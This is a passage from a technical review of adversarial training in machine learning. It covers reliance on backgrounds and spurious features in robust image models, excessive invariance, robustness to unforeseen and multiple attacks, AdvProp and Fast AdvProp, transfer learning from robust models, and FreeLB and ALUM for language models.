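An example with two features illustrates this consequence. The core feature has variance 1, and the correct number is the core feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The spurious feature is the core feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.2. One predictor uses only the core feature, with weights (1, 0), and the other weights both features equally, with weights (0.5, 0.5).

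| Condition | Core feature only | Weight divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| L1 attack, ε = 1 | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| L2 attack, ε = 1 | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| L∞ attack, ε = 1 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| No attack, copy replaced by unrelated noise of the same variance | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Dividing the weight slightly increases the ordinary error, because the predictor takes in half of the copy's noise. But it lowers the L2 norm of the weights from 1 to about 0.71, and with a budget of 1 this saves far more than the noise costs. The sum of the absolute weights is 1 for both predictors, so under an L∞ attack only the extra noise counts and the core predictor is better. In the last row the link between copy and core feature has broken, as it does when a cow walks onto a beach. The predictor that did so well under the L2 attack now has 52 times the error of the other. (The comparison covers only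 these two predictors. With a budget this large, training could also reduce the error under an L∞ attack by shrinking both weights.)

Moayeri and colleagues explain the result as a game between a predictor and an attacker. If the predictor uses only core features, the attacker can use the whole budget on them. If the predictor also uses spurious features, an L1 or L2 attacker has to divide the budget among more features. An L∞ attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so the predictor usually gains nothing by using the spurious ones.

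The exception is a spurious feature on a larger scale than the core features. If the copy in the example were three times as large, the predictor could give it a third of the weight, and changing it by ε would do a third of the damage. Under an L∞ attack, the loss from relying on both features would then fall from 1.25 to about 0.61, well below that of the core predictor. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. The share of the squared weights on spurious features rose with the attack budget under L1 and L2 attacks, but it rose under L∞ attacks only after they scaled up the spurious features.

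The paper states two limits of its theory. The theory treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, but in a photograph they can be mixed, as an animal's colour is with the light of the scene. It also describes the goal of adversarial training with unlimited data, not the result of training on a finite set of pictures.

It also does not refute the first view's account of fragile cues. The same training could remove those cues and strengthen others, such as a meadow, that are hard to reverse but that people know are unreliable.

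### Background reliance in twenty robust models

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether this holds for photographs, using twenty robust models that other researchers had released. The models were ResNet18s and ResNet50s trained on ImageNet with five L2 budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five L∞ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared each with a standard model of the same design.

Their cleanest test uses ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other, from a picture of a random class. Both versions contain pasted objects, so a difference in accuracy should reflect the loss of a helpful background and not clumsy pasting. Nine of the ten L2 models had a larger gap than the standard models, but only five of the ten L∞ models did. The ResNet50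 with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

Waterbirds, another dataset of objects pasted onto backgrounds, gave similar results. The task is to tell land birds from water birds, and in 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird. The researchers kept each network's features fixed, trained only a new final layer, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap was larger in all ten L2 models than in the corresponding standard models, and in six of the ten L∞ models.

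A third approach adds noise to parts of a picture. If noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, the classifier probably depends more on the object. On RIVAL10, a set with ten broad classes, robust models trained under either norm depended relatively less on the object as the training budget grew. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps ImageNet's 1,000 fine classes, this happened with L2 training but not with L∞ training. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that with so many classes, a small change can make a background suggest the wrong class. Background cues would then be small in scale, and their theory predicts that L∞ training gives such cues no advantage. This explanation fits the results, but they did not measure the scale of the cues separately.

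Their evidence from ordinary photographs comes from ObjectNet, a set of pictures that workers took of household objects in their own homes. Robust models did worse on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would suggest. On pictures with added noise or blur, which damage object and background alike, their accuracy stayed roughly proportional to their ImageNet accuracy. This contrast suggests that robust models have trouble with context in particular. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so a robust model might do badly on it for reasons unrelated to backgrounds.

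Lower accuracy could explain some of the gaps, because a classifier that is worse at recognising objects for any reason might rely more on backgrounds. The standard ResNet50 classifies 75.8% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, and the one trained with the largest L2 budget only 56.1%. But the type of training seems to matter too. The ResNet50 trained with the largest L∞ budget is even less accurate, at 54.5%, and across the test suite L∞ models depended less on backgrounds than L2 models of similar accuracy.

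Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether a cue unrelated to the object could make models more robust. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that five classes were mostly reddish and the other five mostly greenish, then trained standard models on them and attacked test pictures that had the same tints. Models were more accurate under attack when the tint was a more reliable guide to the class, and this gain was up to four times the gain in clean accuracy. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack with the common L∞ budget of 8/255 could undo only about an eighth of that. Changes in lighting had the same effect as tints. Robust accuracy rose here because the classifiers had a cue with no connection to the object, which is a serious problem for treating robust accuracy as a sign of understanding.

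Further tests on wider networks and five other designs mostly gave the same result. A wide ResNet50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 had a background gap 1.5 times as large as that of its standard counterpart. But a few L∞ models relied on spurious features less than standard models did. The theory explains how L∞ training could leave such features unused, but not why it would reduce reliance created by standard training, and Moayeri and colleagues leave this question open. The evidence for a shift towards backgrounds is therefore good for L2 training and mixed for L∞ training.

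### Answers that stay the same when they should change

A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, since no alteration changes its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use this extreme case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* to argue that resistance to small changes is worth little unless the classifier still reacts to changes that matter. A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below half brightness black and every pixel above it white. This step removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust. But it can also remove a faint stroke, so that a picture people read as a 4 becomes identical to one they read as a 1.

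A classifier can be excessively invariant and still be almost perfectly accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with points on two spheres around the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. Their classifier decides which sphere a point lies on by measuring its distance from the centre, but it ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. This hardly affects random test points, so it gets almost all of them right. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will still answer "inner". The omission also allows the usual kind of attack, which changes the classifier's answer without changing the correct one. The attacker moves a point along the outer sphere until so much of its length lies in the ignored coordinates that the classifier answers "inner". The usual attack fails on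 points on the inner sphere, so anyone who tried it only there would miss the flaw.

Standard networks have this problem too, so adversarial training cannot be its only source. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier that can also run backwards. Run forwards, it turns a picture into 1,000 class scores and a much larger set of leftover numbers that play no part in the decision. The researchers combined the scores of one picture with the leftover numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network's accuracy was close to that of a ResNet18, and an approximate version of the attack also worked on a ResNet152. The researchers attribute the problem to the usual training loss,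 which does not push the network to use other features once a few predict the label well.

Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the leftover numbers, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. If that succeeds, the information about the label has to go into the class scores.

Tramèr and colleagues used their altered digits to test whether adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. For each digit, they searched for the most similar digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and then moved the pixels towards it within the budget. They also used an L0 budget, which limits how many pixels may change but not by how much. Changing about 26 pixels was usually enough to turn one digit into another, and people agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 such alterations. They then kept only the alterations that had changed what people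 saw, and counted how often each model gave the new, correct label.

| Alteration | Standard model | Robust model, L∞ budget 0.3 | Robust model, L2 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A limited number of pixels (L0) | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| L∞ change of 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| L∞ change of 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The zero is the most informative entry because the alterations in that row lie within the L∞ model's budget, and the model gave all of them the old label, as it was trained to do. Many of the other alterations exceed the robust models' budgets, so they fall outside what those models were trained to resist, but the robust models still did worse than the standard one. The percentages come from small samples, since only about a fifth of the automated changes at 0.3 had altered what people saw. However, a series of models trained with increasing budgets showed the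 same trend, agreeing with people less often about the altered digits as the budget grew.

Resistance to ordinary attacks barely extends past the training budget, so a digit model trained at 0.3 has little protection at 0.4. Excessive invariance extends further past the budget, according to Tramèr and colleagues. A model trained at 0.2 did worse than a standard model on alterations of 0.3 and more. Even training budgets below 0.1 did some harm, so a smaller budget would reduce the problem without removing it.

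Mathematical guarantees do not help either. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that no change within that limit alters the correct label.

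This fault does not lower accuracy on ordinary digits, because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. They are all centred and upright, so some crude properties predict the class well. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and an L∞ change of 0.4 does not destroy it. But an 8 drawn with a thin pen has fewer bright pixels and is still an 8. Tramèr and colleagues call such properties overly robust features. Unlike the fragile cues in the previous section, they survive the attack, but they too predict the label in the dataset without defining the object. When the researchers added small rotations and shifts to the training attack, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than a standard model.

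It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite an L∞ change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, and some defences for CIFAR-10 aim at budgets of 32/255, at which an attacker can visibly blend one class into another. But Tramèr and colleagues offer no comparable test with human labels at 4/255 or 8/255, the budgets used for most robust models. They expect the problem to appear once researchers can train photograph classifiers for larger budgets. One reason to believe them is that the change needed to erase an object depends on its size in the picture, so a fixed L2 budget that is modest for a close-up of a bird could be enough to erase a distant one.

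However, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier experiments it was hard to construct two inputs of different classes that get nearly identical class scores from a robust model, though this is easy with standard models. Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce the kind of invariance found in the ImageNet experiment with borrowed class scores, where the pictures could differ by any amount. The digit results are compatible with this because they concern final labels and changes of limited size. Together, the results suggest that robust models keep more information about a picture in their scores but draw their class boundaries too far from the training examples.

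### Attacks that the training left out

The norms used in training cover a small part of what an attacker could do. A white 20-by-20-pixel square on a dark 224-by-224-pixel photograph covers less than 1% of it and rarely hides the object. But it changes some pixel values by their full range, and its L2 size is about 35, seven times the largest L2 budget among the models that Moayeri and colleagues tested. Norm-based training doesn't guarantee robustness to such patches or to rotations of a few degrees.

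Kang and colleagues measured how training against one attack affects accuracy against others. They trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on six attacks: L1 changes, warping, JPEG distortion, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with striped patterns. They ran each attack at six strengths, added up a model's accuracies, divided the sum by the corresponding sum for the best models trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. A score of 50 means the model was half as accurate as those best models. Budgets in the table use pixel values from 0 to 255.

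| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ (16) and L2 (4,800) together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

L∞ training with a budget of up to 4 improved both resistance to the training attack and the score on the six other attacks. At larger budgets, the score on the other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8, while resistance to the training attack kept rising or stayed high. Someone who tested only L∞ attacks would have chosen a model trained with a budget of 16 or 32, which failed more often against the other attacks. This is the clearest case of more adversarial training moving failures from one type of attack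 to others.

Yet even the worst robust model in the table scored more than twice as high on unforeseen attacks as the standard model. Compared with no adversarial training, the training usually narrowed existing gaps without closing them, rather than opening new ones. L2 training also produced large gains against warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like small independent changes to pixels. These gains would be hard to explain if the training had only fixed the faults that its own attack exploits. Fog was the exception, with no substantial improvement. Models trained on each attack directly scored above 80 and often above 90, so large gaps remained.

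Training on other kinds of attack can transfer less well. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformation, which warps the image, gave models poor protection against some other attacks and at times made them more vulnerable to those attacks.

Classifiers can gain some protection against unforeseen attacks without training on adversarial examples. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each training picture, raised the average score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion pictures raised its score only from 13.4 to 19.0. Both gains are much smaller than those from L2 training, but unlike L2 training, these methods did not lower clean accuracy.

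### Training against several attacks at once

If a classifier still fails on attacks left out of its training, the natural response is to include more of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried two ways of doing this. At each training step, they ran every attack on a picture, then trained the classifier either on all the results or only on the one with the highest loss.

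They also prove that some kinds of robustness can conflict. Their proof uses the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a small L∞ attack reverses all 10,000 weak features but leaves the strong one intact. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it barely affects the weak features, because it can change their sum by at most 2 and that sum is typically around 300.

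A classifier can therefore withstand the L∞ attack by using the strong feature or the L1 attack by using the weak ones, but it cannot do both. After the L∞ attack, an input from class A usually has a strong feature that points to A and weak features that point to B. An input from class B looks the same after the L1 attack, which makes the strong feature point to A and leaves the weak ones pointing to B. The classifier has to give both inputs the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Tramèr and Boneh show that its average accuracy over the two attacks cannot exceed 50%, which is what it would get by always giving the same answer.

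They prove a similar conflict between resisting L∞ changes and resisting small rotations or shifts. If the strong feature sits at one place in the picture and the attacker can shift the picture by up to three pixels in each direction, the feature may land in any of 49 positions, hidden among weak ones. A classifier can ignore all 49 positions, but then it depends on the weak features, and L∞ attacks fool it.

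Real pictures have many strong features, not one, and Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the conflict is unavoidable for them. It did appear in their experiments, but it was smaller. Models trained on several attacks usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error on each than models trained on that attack alone. The exception was digits, where a model trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together seemed robust to all three, but its accuracy dropped to 52% under attacks that do not use gradients. It had learned to resist L∞ attacks in a way that made its gradients useless for finding L1 and L2 changes. The attacks used in training therefore missed weaknesses that remained, a problem called gradient masking.

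A model that resists each of several attacks may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh mixed partial L∞ changes with partial rotations and shifts, and the mixture reduced accuracy further than either alone. Mixing two kinds of norm-limited change did not have this effect on CIFAR-10. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) generalizes the problem by defining an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change that the training allowed for, and others too. So accuracy against this attacker cannot exceed accuracy against the attacks in training, and it may be far lower.

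Kang and colleagues' experiment also gave discouraging results. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training doubled the computation but raised the average score on unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding them to training on L1 attacks or on warping made the results worse. Training on more attacks protects against those attacks, with some drawbacks, but in these tests it gave hardly any protection against new ones.

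*Auto-ART* (2026) describes models trained only on L∞ attacks as "catastrophically vulnerable to other norms". It proposes adding other norms, rotations and content changes to the training one at a time, with an extra loss term to preserve earlier robustness. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, claims the best results so far for CIFAR-10 models facing L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), training against all three norms lowered robust accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10, although errors still fell as the number of training images grew. The training sets had at most 10,000 images, so these results are weak evidence about large models.

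Such results are hard to compare because "union" robustness has more than one meaning. *S2O* counts a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. *Generalist++* (2025) averages the accuracies under L∞ and L2 attacks. A model with 60% accuracy under one and 20% under the other would score 40% by the average but at most 20% by the stricter count. The stricter count is the relevant one when an attacker can choose the method for each picture, and an average can hide a weakness that training has moved.

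A more ambitious reply is to replace the norms with a distance that follows human perception. The budget could then include a slight rotation or thin fog, which people hardly notice, and exclude the few bright pixels that turn a 3 into a 5. This would address both incomplete lists of attacks and wrong labels. Tramèr and colleagues' proof shows that there is no easy way to find a perfect distance, but an imperfect one could still be better than L∞. But if a neural network computes the distance, an attacker may exploit that network's errors. A better distance also would not by itself stop a classifier from relying on the meadow behind a cow. People notice when the meadow becomes a beach, so that change would fall outside the budget even though the cow is the same.

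## The third view: the benefit depends on how the examples are used

Most of the robust models discussed so far learned only from attacked pictures, but training can also keep the original photographs and add attacked ones as extra examples. On the third view, the same kind of attack can raise or lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, depending on how strong it is, how many attacked pictures the training includes and how the network processes them.

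Ordinary training already flips and crops photographs at random, so that the network trains on more varied pictures and cannot simply memorise its training set. This practice, called data augmentation, is a kind of regularisation, which means any measure that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Adversarial examples could serve the same purpose, but unlike random crops, they change as the network learns.

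Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, tried this on EfficientNets, a family of image networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. Training B3 only on attacked ImageNet pictures gave it a clean accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 81.7% for the standard model. Training on attacked pictures first and clean ones afterwards brought it to 81.5%. For B7, training only on attacked pictures also lowered accuracy, but the two-stage schedule raised it to 84.8%, slightly above the standard model's 84.5%. Both schedules used the same attack, so the attacked pictures could not be purely harmful. Xie and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell because attacked and clean pictures have different statistics, and designed a method called AdvProp to handle the mismatch.

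### How AdvProp separates the two kinds of picture

The method changes a component called batch normalisation. Each feature in a network produces a value for every picture in a batch. Batch normalisation subtracts the batch's mean value, divides by the standard deviation, and rescales the result with two learned parameters. This keeps the values in a steady range as training changes the earlier layers. At test time, the network uses averages of the means and standard deviations stored during training.

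The stored averages can mislead if the batches mix two kinds of picture. Suppose that a feature's readings have a mean of 2 on clean pictures and 4 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. In an even mixture, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.4. A clean picture with a reading of 3 is one standard deviation above the clean average, but the mixed statistics turn its reading into 0, as if it were perfectly typical. AdvProp therefore gives the network a second, auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers. Each training step then goes as follows:

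1. Take a batch of clean photographs and attack them with PGD, running the network with the auxiliary layers.
2. Run the clean photographs through the network with the main layers and compute their loss.
3. Run the attacked photographs through the network with the auxiliary layers and compute their loss under the original labels.
4. Add the two losses and update the parameters.

All other layers are shared, so they learn from both kinds of picture. After training, the network classifies new photographs without the auxiliary layers.

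Xie and colleagues tested B7 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on three harder collections. ImageNet-C adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces an object's texture but keeps its shape. The middle row of the table gives the results of training on the same mixture of clean and attacked pictures without the auxiliary layers.

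| Training of EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 59.4% | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| Mixed, one set of layers | 85.1% | 56.0% | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| AdvProp | 85.2% | 52.9% | 44.7% | 26.6% |

AdvProp improved on standard training by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on ImageNet-C, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet. The auxiliary layers accounted for less than half of the gain on ImageNet, but about half or more of the gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A.

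The auxiliary layers mattered much more in ResNets. Mixed training without them lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which uses them, raised it by 0.4. Even the much deeper ResNet-200 lost 1.4 points without them and gained 0.8 with them, so a large network does not always avoid the loss by size alone. Xie and colleagues do not explain why the two families differ.

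Several of their other results fit the idea that the attacked pictures act as augmentation. B0 did best with the weakest attack, a budget of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and B7 with a budget of 4, which suggests that a small network has less capacity for difficult examples. Letting the attack exceed its budget worked about as well. The gains from AdvProp also overlapped with those from AutoAugment, a standard set of automatic picture alterations. On B7 with only basic alterations, AutoAugment added 0.5 points, AdvProp 0.9, and both together 1.2, less than the sum. AdvProp helped B7 more than AutoAugment did, but it helped B0 slightly less.

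The reason the auxiliary layers help is less certain. They have their own rescaling parameters as well as their own statistics, and later work suggests that the separate parameters matter more. This affects whether the method should carry over to current vision transformers, which have rescaling parameters but usually normalise each picture separately, so they have no batch statistics to mix up. The experiments used EfficientNets and ResNets, so they cannot show whether transformers would gain as much.

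### What the gain costs

With a five-step attack, AdvProp takes seven times as much computation as standard training, because each photograph needs one forward and backward pass through the network as a clean example, five to build the attack and one as an attacked example. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the gain remains when computation is held equal. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and shortened some AdvProp runs to use no more computation than standard training.

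| Training of ResNet-50 | Computation | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5% |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 3× | 77.5% | 54.3% |
| AdvProp, five steps, shortened | 1× | 66.8% | 66.2% |
| AdvProp, one step, shortened | 1× | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4% |

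The low 66.8% comes from a run that went through the photographs only 15 times instead of 105, and a standard model would also do worse with such short training. The original AdvProp comparison lacks a standard model trained with seven times the computation, which would be a better control. Some of the gain from 76.2% to 77.0% could come from longer training rather than from the attacks.

Fast AdvProp reduces the computation needed by attacking only a fifth of the pictures, with a single step, and by reusing the attack's computations to update the parameters. One pass through the data still takes 1.2 times as much computation as usual, so Mei and colleagues cut the number of passes from 105 to 87. With total computation equal to that of standard training, the gain on ordinary photographs was only 0.3 points for ResNet-50, zero for ResNet-101 and 0.3 for ResNet-152. The gains on ImageNet-C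 were larger, at 2.1, 3.0 and 2.5 points respectively. Attacking half of the pictures instead of a fifth lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy to 75.4%, below the standard model's, because the extra attacks meant fewer passes for the same total computation.

An early version of the method also failed, because the network learned a shortcut that the attack itself had created. During training, the network classified 88.0% of attacked pictures correctly but only 73.3% of clean ones, although the attacked ones should be harder. Each attack depends on the correct label, and batch normalisation lets information pass between the pictures in a batch, so attacking and training on the same batch leaked the labels to the network. Shuffling the attacked pictures between batches solved the problem and raised accuracy on new photographs from 74.5% to 75.1%.

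These gains don't imply that the finished classifier can resist an attacker. Xie and colleagues report accuracy on difficult photographs, but not under attack. In AdvProp, the attacked pictures never pass through the main normalisation layers, the ones the finished network uses. Fast AdvProp adds only a small share of weak, one-step attacks. Someone who needs protection against PGD would have to measure it separately, and could well find that the classifier has very little.

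### Better starting points for other tasks

A classifier trained on ImageNet is often the starting point for another task, such as telling aircraft models apart. This is called transfer learning. A researcher can keep the network's features fixed and train only a new final layer, or train the whole network on the new task. Standard models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, so robust models, which are less accurate, should transfer worse.

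In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared robust and standard models on 12 image datasets. They trained robust models with several L2 budgets, chose the best budget for each task, and then measured accuracy again with new random starting points so that the result wouldn't depend on a lucky run. With fixed features, the best robust model had higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks. The gains ranged from 0.06 percentage points on pictures of textures to 21 points on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 81.2%.

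The advantage was much smaller when the whole network could adapt. Accuracy rose from 86.2% to 89.2% on CIFAR-100, and by about 0.5 to 1.4 points on seven other tasks. The remaining four tasks, which involved aircraft, cars, flowers and pets, showed no clear difference. Robust starting points also helped networks that locate objects in a picture or trace their outlines.

Salman and colleagues think that accuracy and robustness affect transfer separately. To test this, they trained six network designs with the same budget of 3. Among these robust models, as among standard ones, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better to CIFAR-10. But a robust model could do better on CIFAR-10 than a standard model of the same design that was more accurate on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a DenseNet-161 from 77.4% to 66.1%, yet raised its accuracy after transfer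 to CIFAR-10 from 97.8% to 98.7%. With the same attack and network, accuracy on pets fell from 94.6% to 91.9%, so the benefit depended on the new task.

One explanation is that adversarial training produces better general features, as the first view would suggest. Another is the size of the pictures. The researchers enlarged CIFAR's 32-by-32 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying them, so each original pixel covers about 49 pixels and the L2 distance between two photographs becomes roughly seven times as large. A robust model that ignores small changes can still detect these larger differences. It also loses little by ignoring fine detail, because the enlarged pictures contain none.

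To test the second explanation, Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in all 12 collections to 32 by 32 and enlarged them again. The other ten collections then behaved much like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as the explanation predicts. With the original pictures, the best budgets for those ten had been about a tenth as large. A budget of 0.1 lowers a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by only about one point, so on most tasks the useful models were only mildly robust. The largest gains may therefore be due more to the pictures' low resolution than to knowledge of objects.

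Salman and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes merely from ignoring texture. Models trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which makes texture a poor guide to the label, transferred less well than robust models on every task they compared. This counts against that explanation, but the researchers still call the cause an open problem. They also note that earlier work had found the opposite result, with standard models giving better clean accuracy after transfer.

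Their networks were ResNets and other convolutional designs, and it is unclear whether current transformers show the same gain. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical setting, an adversarially trained transformer can reach the best possible accuracy under attack on new tasks after seeing only clean examples of them, while a standard one cannot. This result supports the transfer of robustness, but it does not show whether adversarial training still improves accuracy on unaltered inputs.

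### Small changes to the numbers behind words

Adversarial training is difficult to apply to text because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Replacing it with another word may change the meaning, which may make the original label wrong. However, language models first turn each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers can make small changes to these numbers, as image attacks do to pixels. The result usually doesn't correspond to any word, so an attacker couldn't type it, but it can still be used for training.

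Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, used this method when adapting language models to particular tasks. Ordinary PGD training updates the model using only the result of the last attack step. FreeLB computes at every step how the model's parameters should change, then averages these changes and makes one update. The model therefore learns from several versions of each sentence, ranging from slightly to more strongly altered, with almost no more computation than PGD.

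On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, FreeLB raised the score of the model BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4. The score of the stronger RoBERTa-large rose from 88.5 to 88.8, though the 88.8 came from combining seven models for each task. A fairer comparison is RoBERTa-large's median score over five runs, which rose from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and from 85.6 to 88.1 on RTE, a small set of inference questions. On MNLI, also an inference task but with 393,000 training examples, the gain was only 0.4 points. Regularisation would explain this pattern, since models are more likely to overfit small datasets, but the models also had more room to improve on CoLA and RTE.

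Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to greater stability, meaning that small changes to the embeddings have less effect on a model trained with FreeLB. Their measurements only partly support this. On CoLA, the model trained with ordinary PGD was far less stable than the standard model but scored higher, at 70.8 compared with 69.9. The worst small change raised its loss about 20 times as much. On MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same, the FreeLB model was more stable than the standard model but scored lower, at 91.2 compared with 91.7. These figures are weak evidence because they come from a few models whose training is unstable, but they suggest that stability and accuracy need not improve together.

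Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the attack to an earlier stage, called pre-training, in which a model learns to fill in missing words in ordinary text. Several words may fit a gap equally well, so punishing every answer but the original could be a mistake. Their method, ALUM, therefore compares the model's answer after the attack with its own answer before it. The loss for a text x with missing word y is

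L(f(x), y) + α · max over δ of L(f(x + δ), f(x))

where f is the model, δ is the change to the embeddings and α determines how much weight stability receives. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalises answers that change under attack.

Computing attacks makes training slower, so Liu and colleagues also trained a standard BERT model for about as long as the ALUM model. On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, standard BERT scored 88.5, BERT with longer training 89.6 and the ALUM model 90.8. About half of the gain came from longer training. The evidence that the attacks themselves help is stronger for RoBERTa-large. Another 100,000 steps of standard pre-training raised its MNLI score only from 90.2 to 90.3, whereas ALUM raised it to 90.9.

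Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on photographs but raises it on text. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. Pre-training may help because it uses unlabelled text, and changes to embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do. FreeLB improves scores with labelled examples alone, so unlabelled text cannot be the whole explanation. A third possibility is that any small change to the embeddings would help. A comparison with random changes of the same size could test this, but the main experiments compare FreeLB only with standard training and other attacks.

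ALUM also did better on passages with added distracting sentences, scoring 60.4 compared with 56.2 for the BERT model with longer training. That is a useful gain on difficult text, but the passages are a fixed test and were not designed to attack the finished model. The evidence on stronger models is mixed. FreeLB helped the more capable ALBERT less than RoBERTa on most GLUE tasks, but ALUM's gain on MNLI was slightly larger for the large RoBERTa than for the small one. All of these models are several years old and much smaller than current language models, so it is uncertain whether the gains would hold for those.

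### Accuracy without resistance

The third view predicts that accuracy on unaltered inputs and resistance to attack can move independently. The first view predicts that better features and robustness should come together, and the second predicts gains mainly against the training attack and similar ones. Neither explains why changing only the normalisation layers in Xie and colleagues' ResNet-50 turned a 3.2-point loss of accuracy into a 0.4-point gain. This result is consistent with the loss of accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' model, because their proof limits the accuracy of classifiers that resist the attack, and AdvProp's finished network may not resist it.

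Running PGD against that finished network would be a direct test. If the network's robust accuracy were close to a standard model's but it kept its gains on corrupted photographs, the attacked pictures would have helped without making the classifier robust. High robust accuracy would favour the first view instead. A second test would replace the attacks with random changes of the same size, keeping the auxiliary layers and amount of computation the same. If the gains didn't change, there would be little reason to credit the attack rather than the extra variety in the training data.

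## Attacking the features a classifier relies on most

An adversary who is allowed to cover a region of a picture, or paste something into it, can attack a classifier's diagnostic feature, the part or pattern on which its decision depends most. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels cannot hide part of an object. Attacks on diagnostic features therefore give a different reason to expect adversarial training to teach a classifier about objects, one that doesn't involve cues too faint for people to see.

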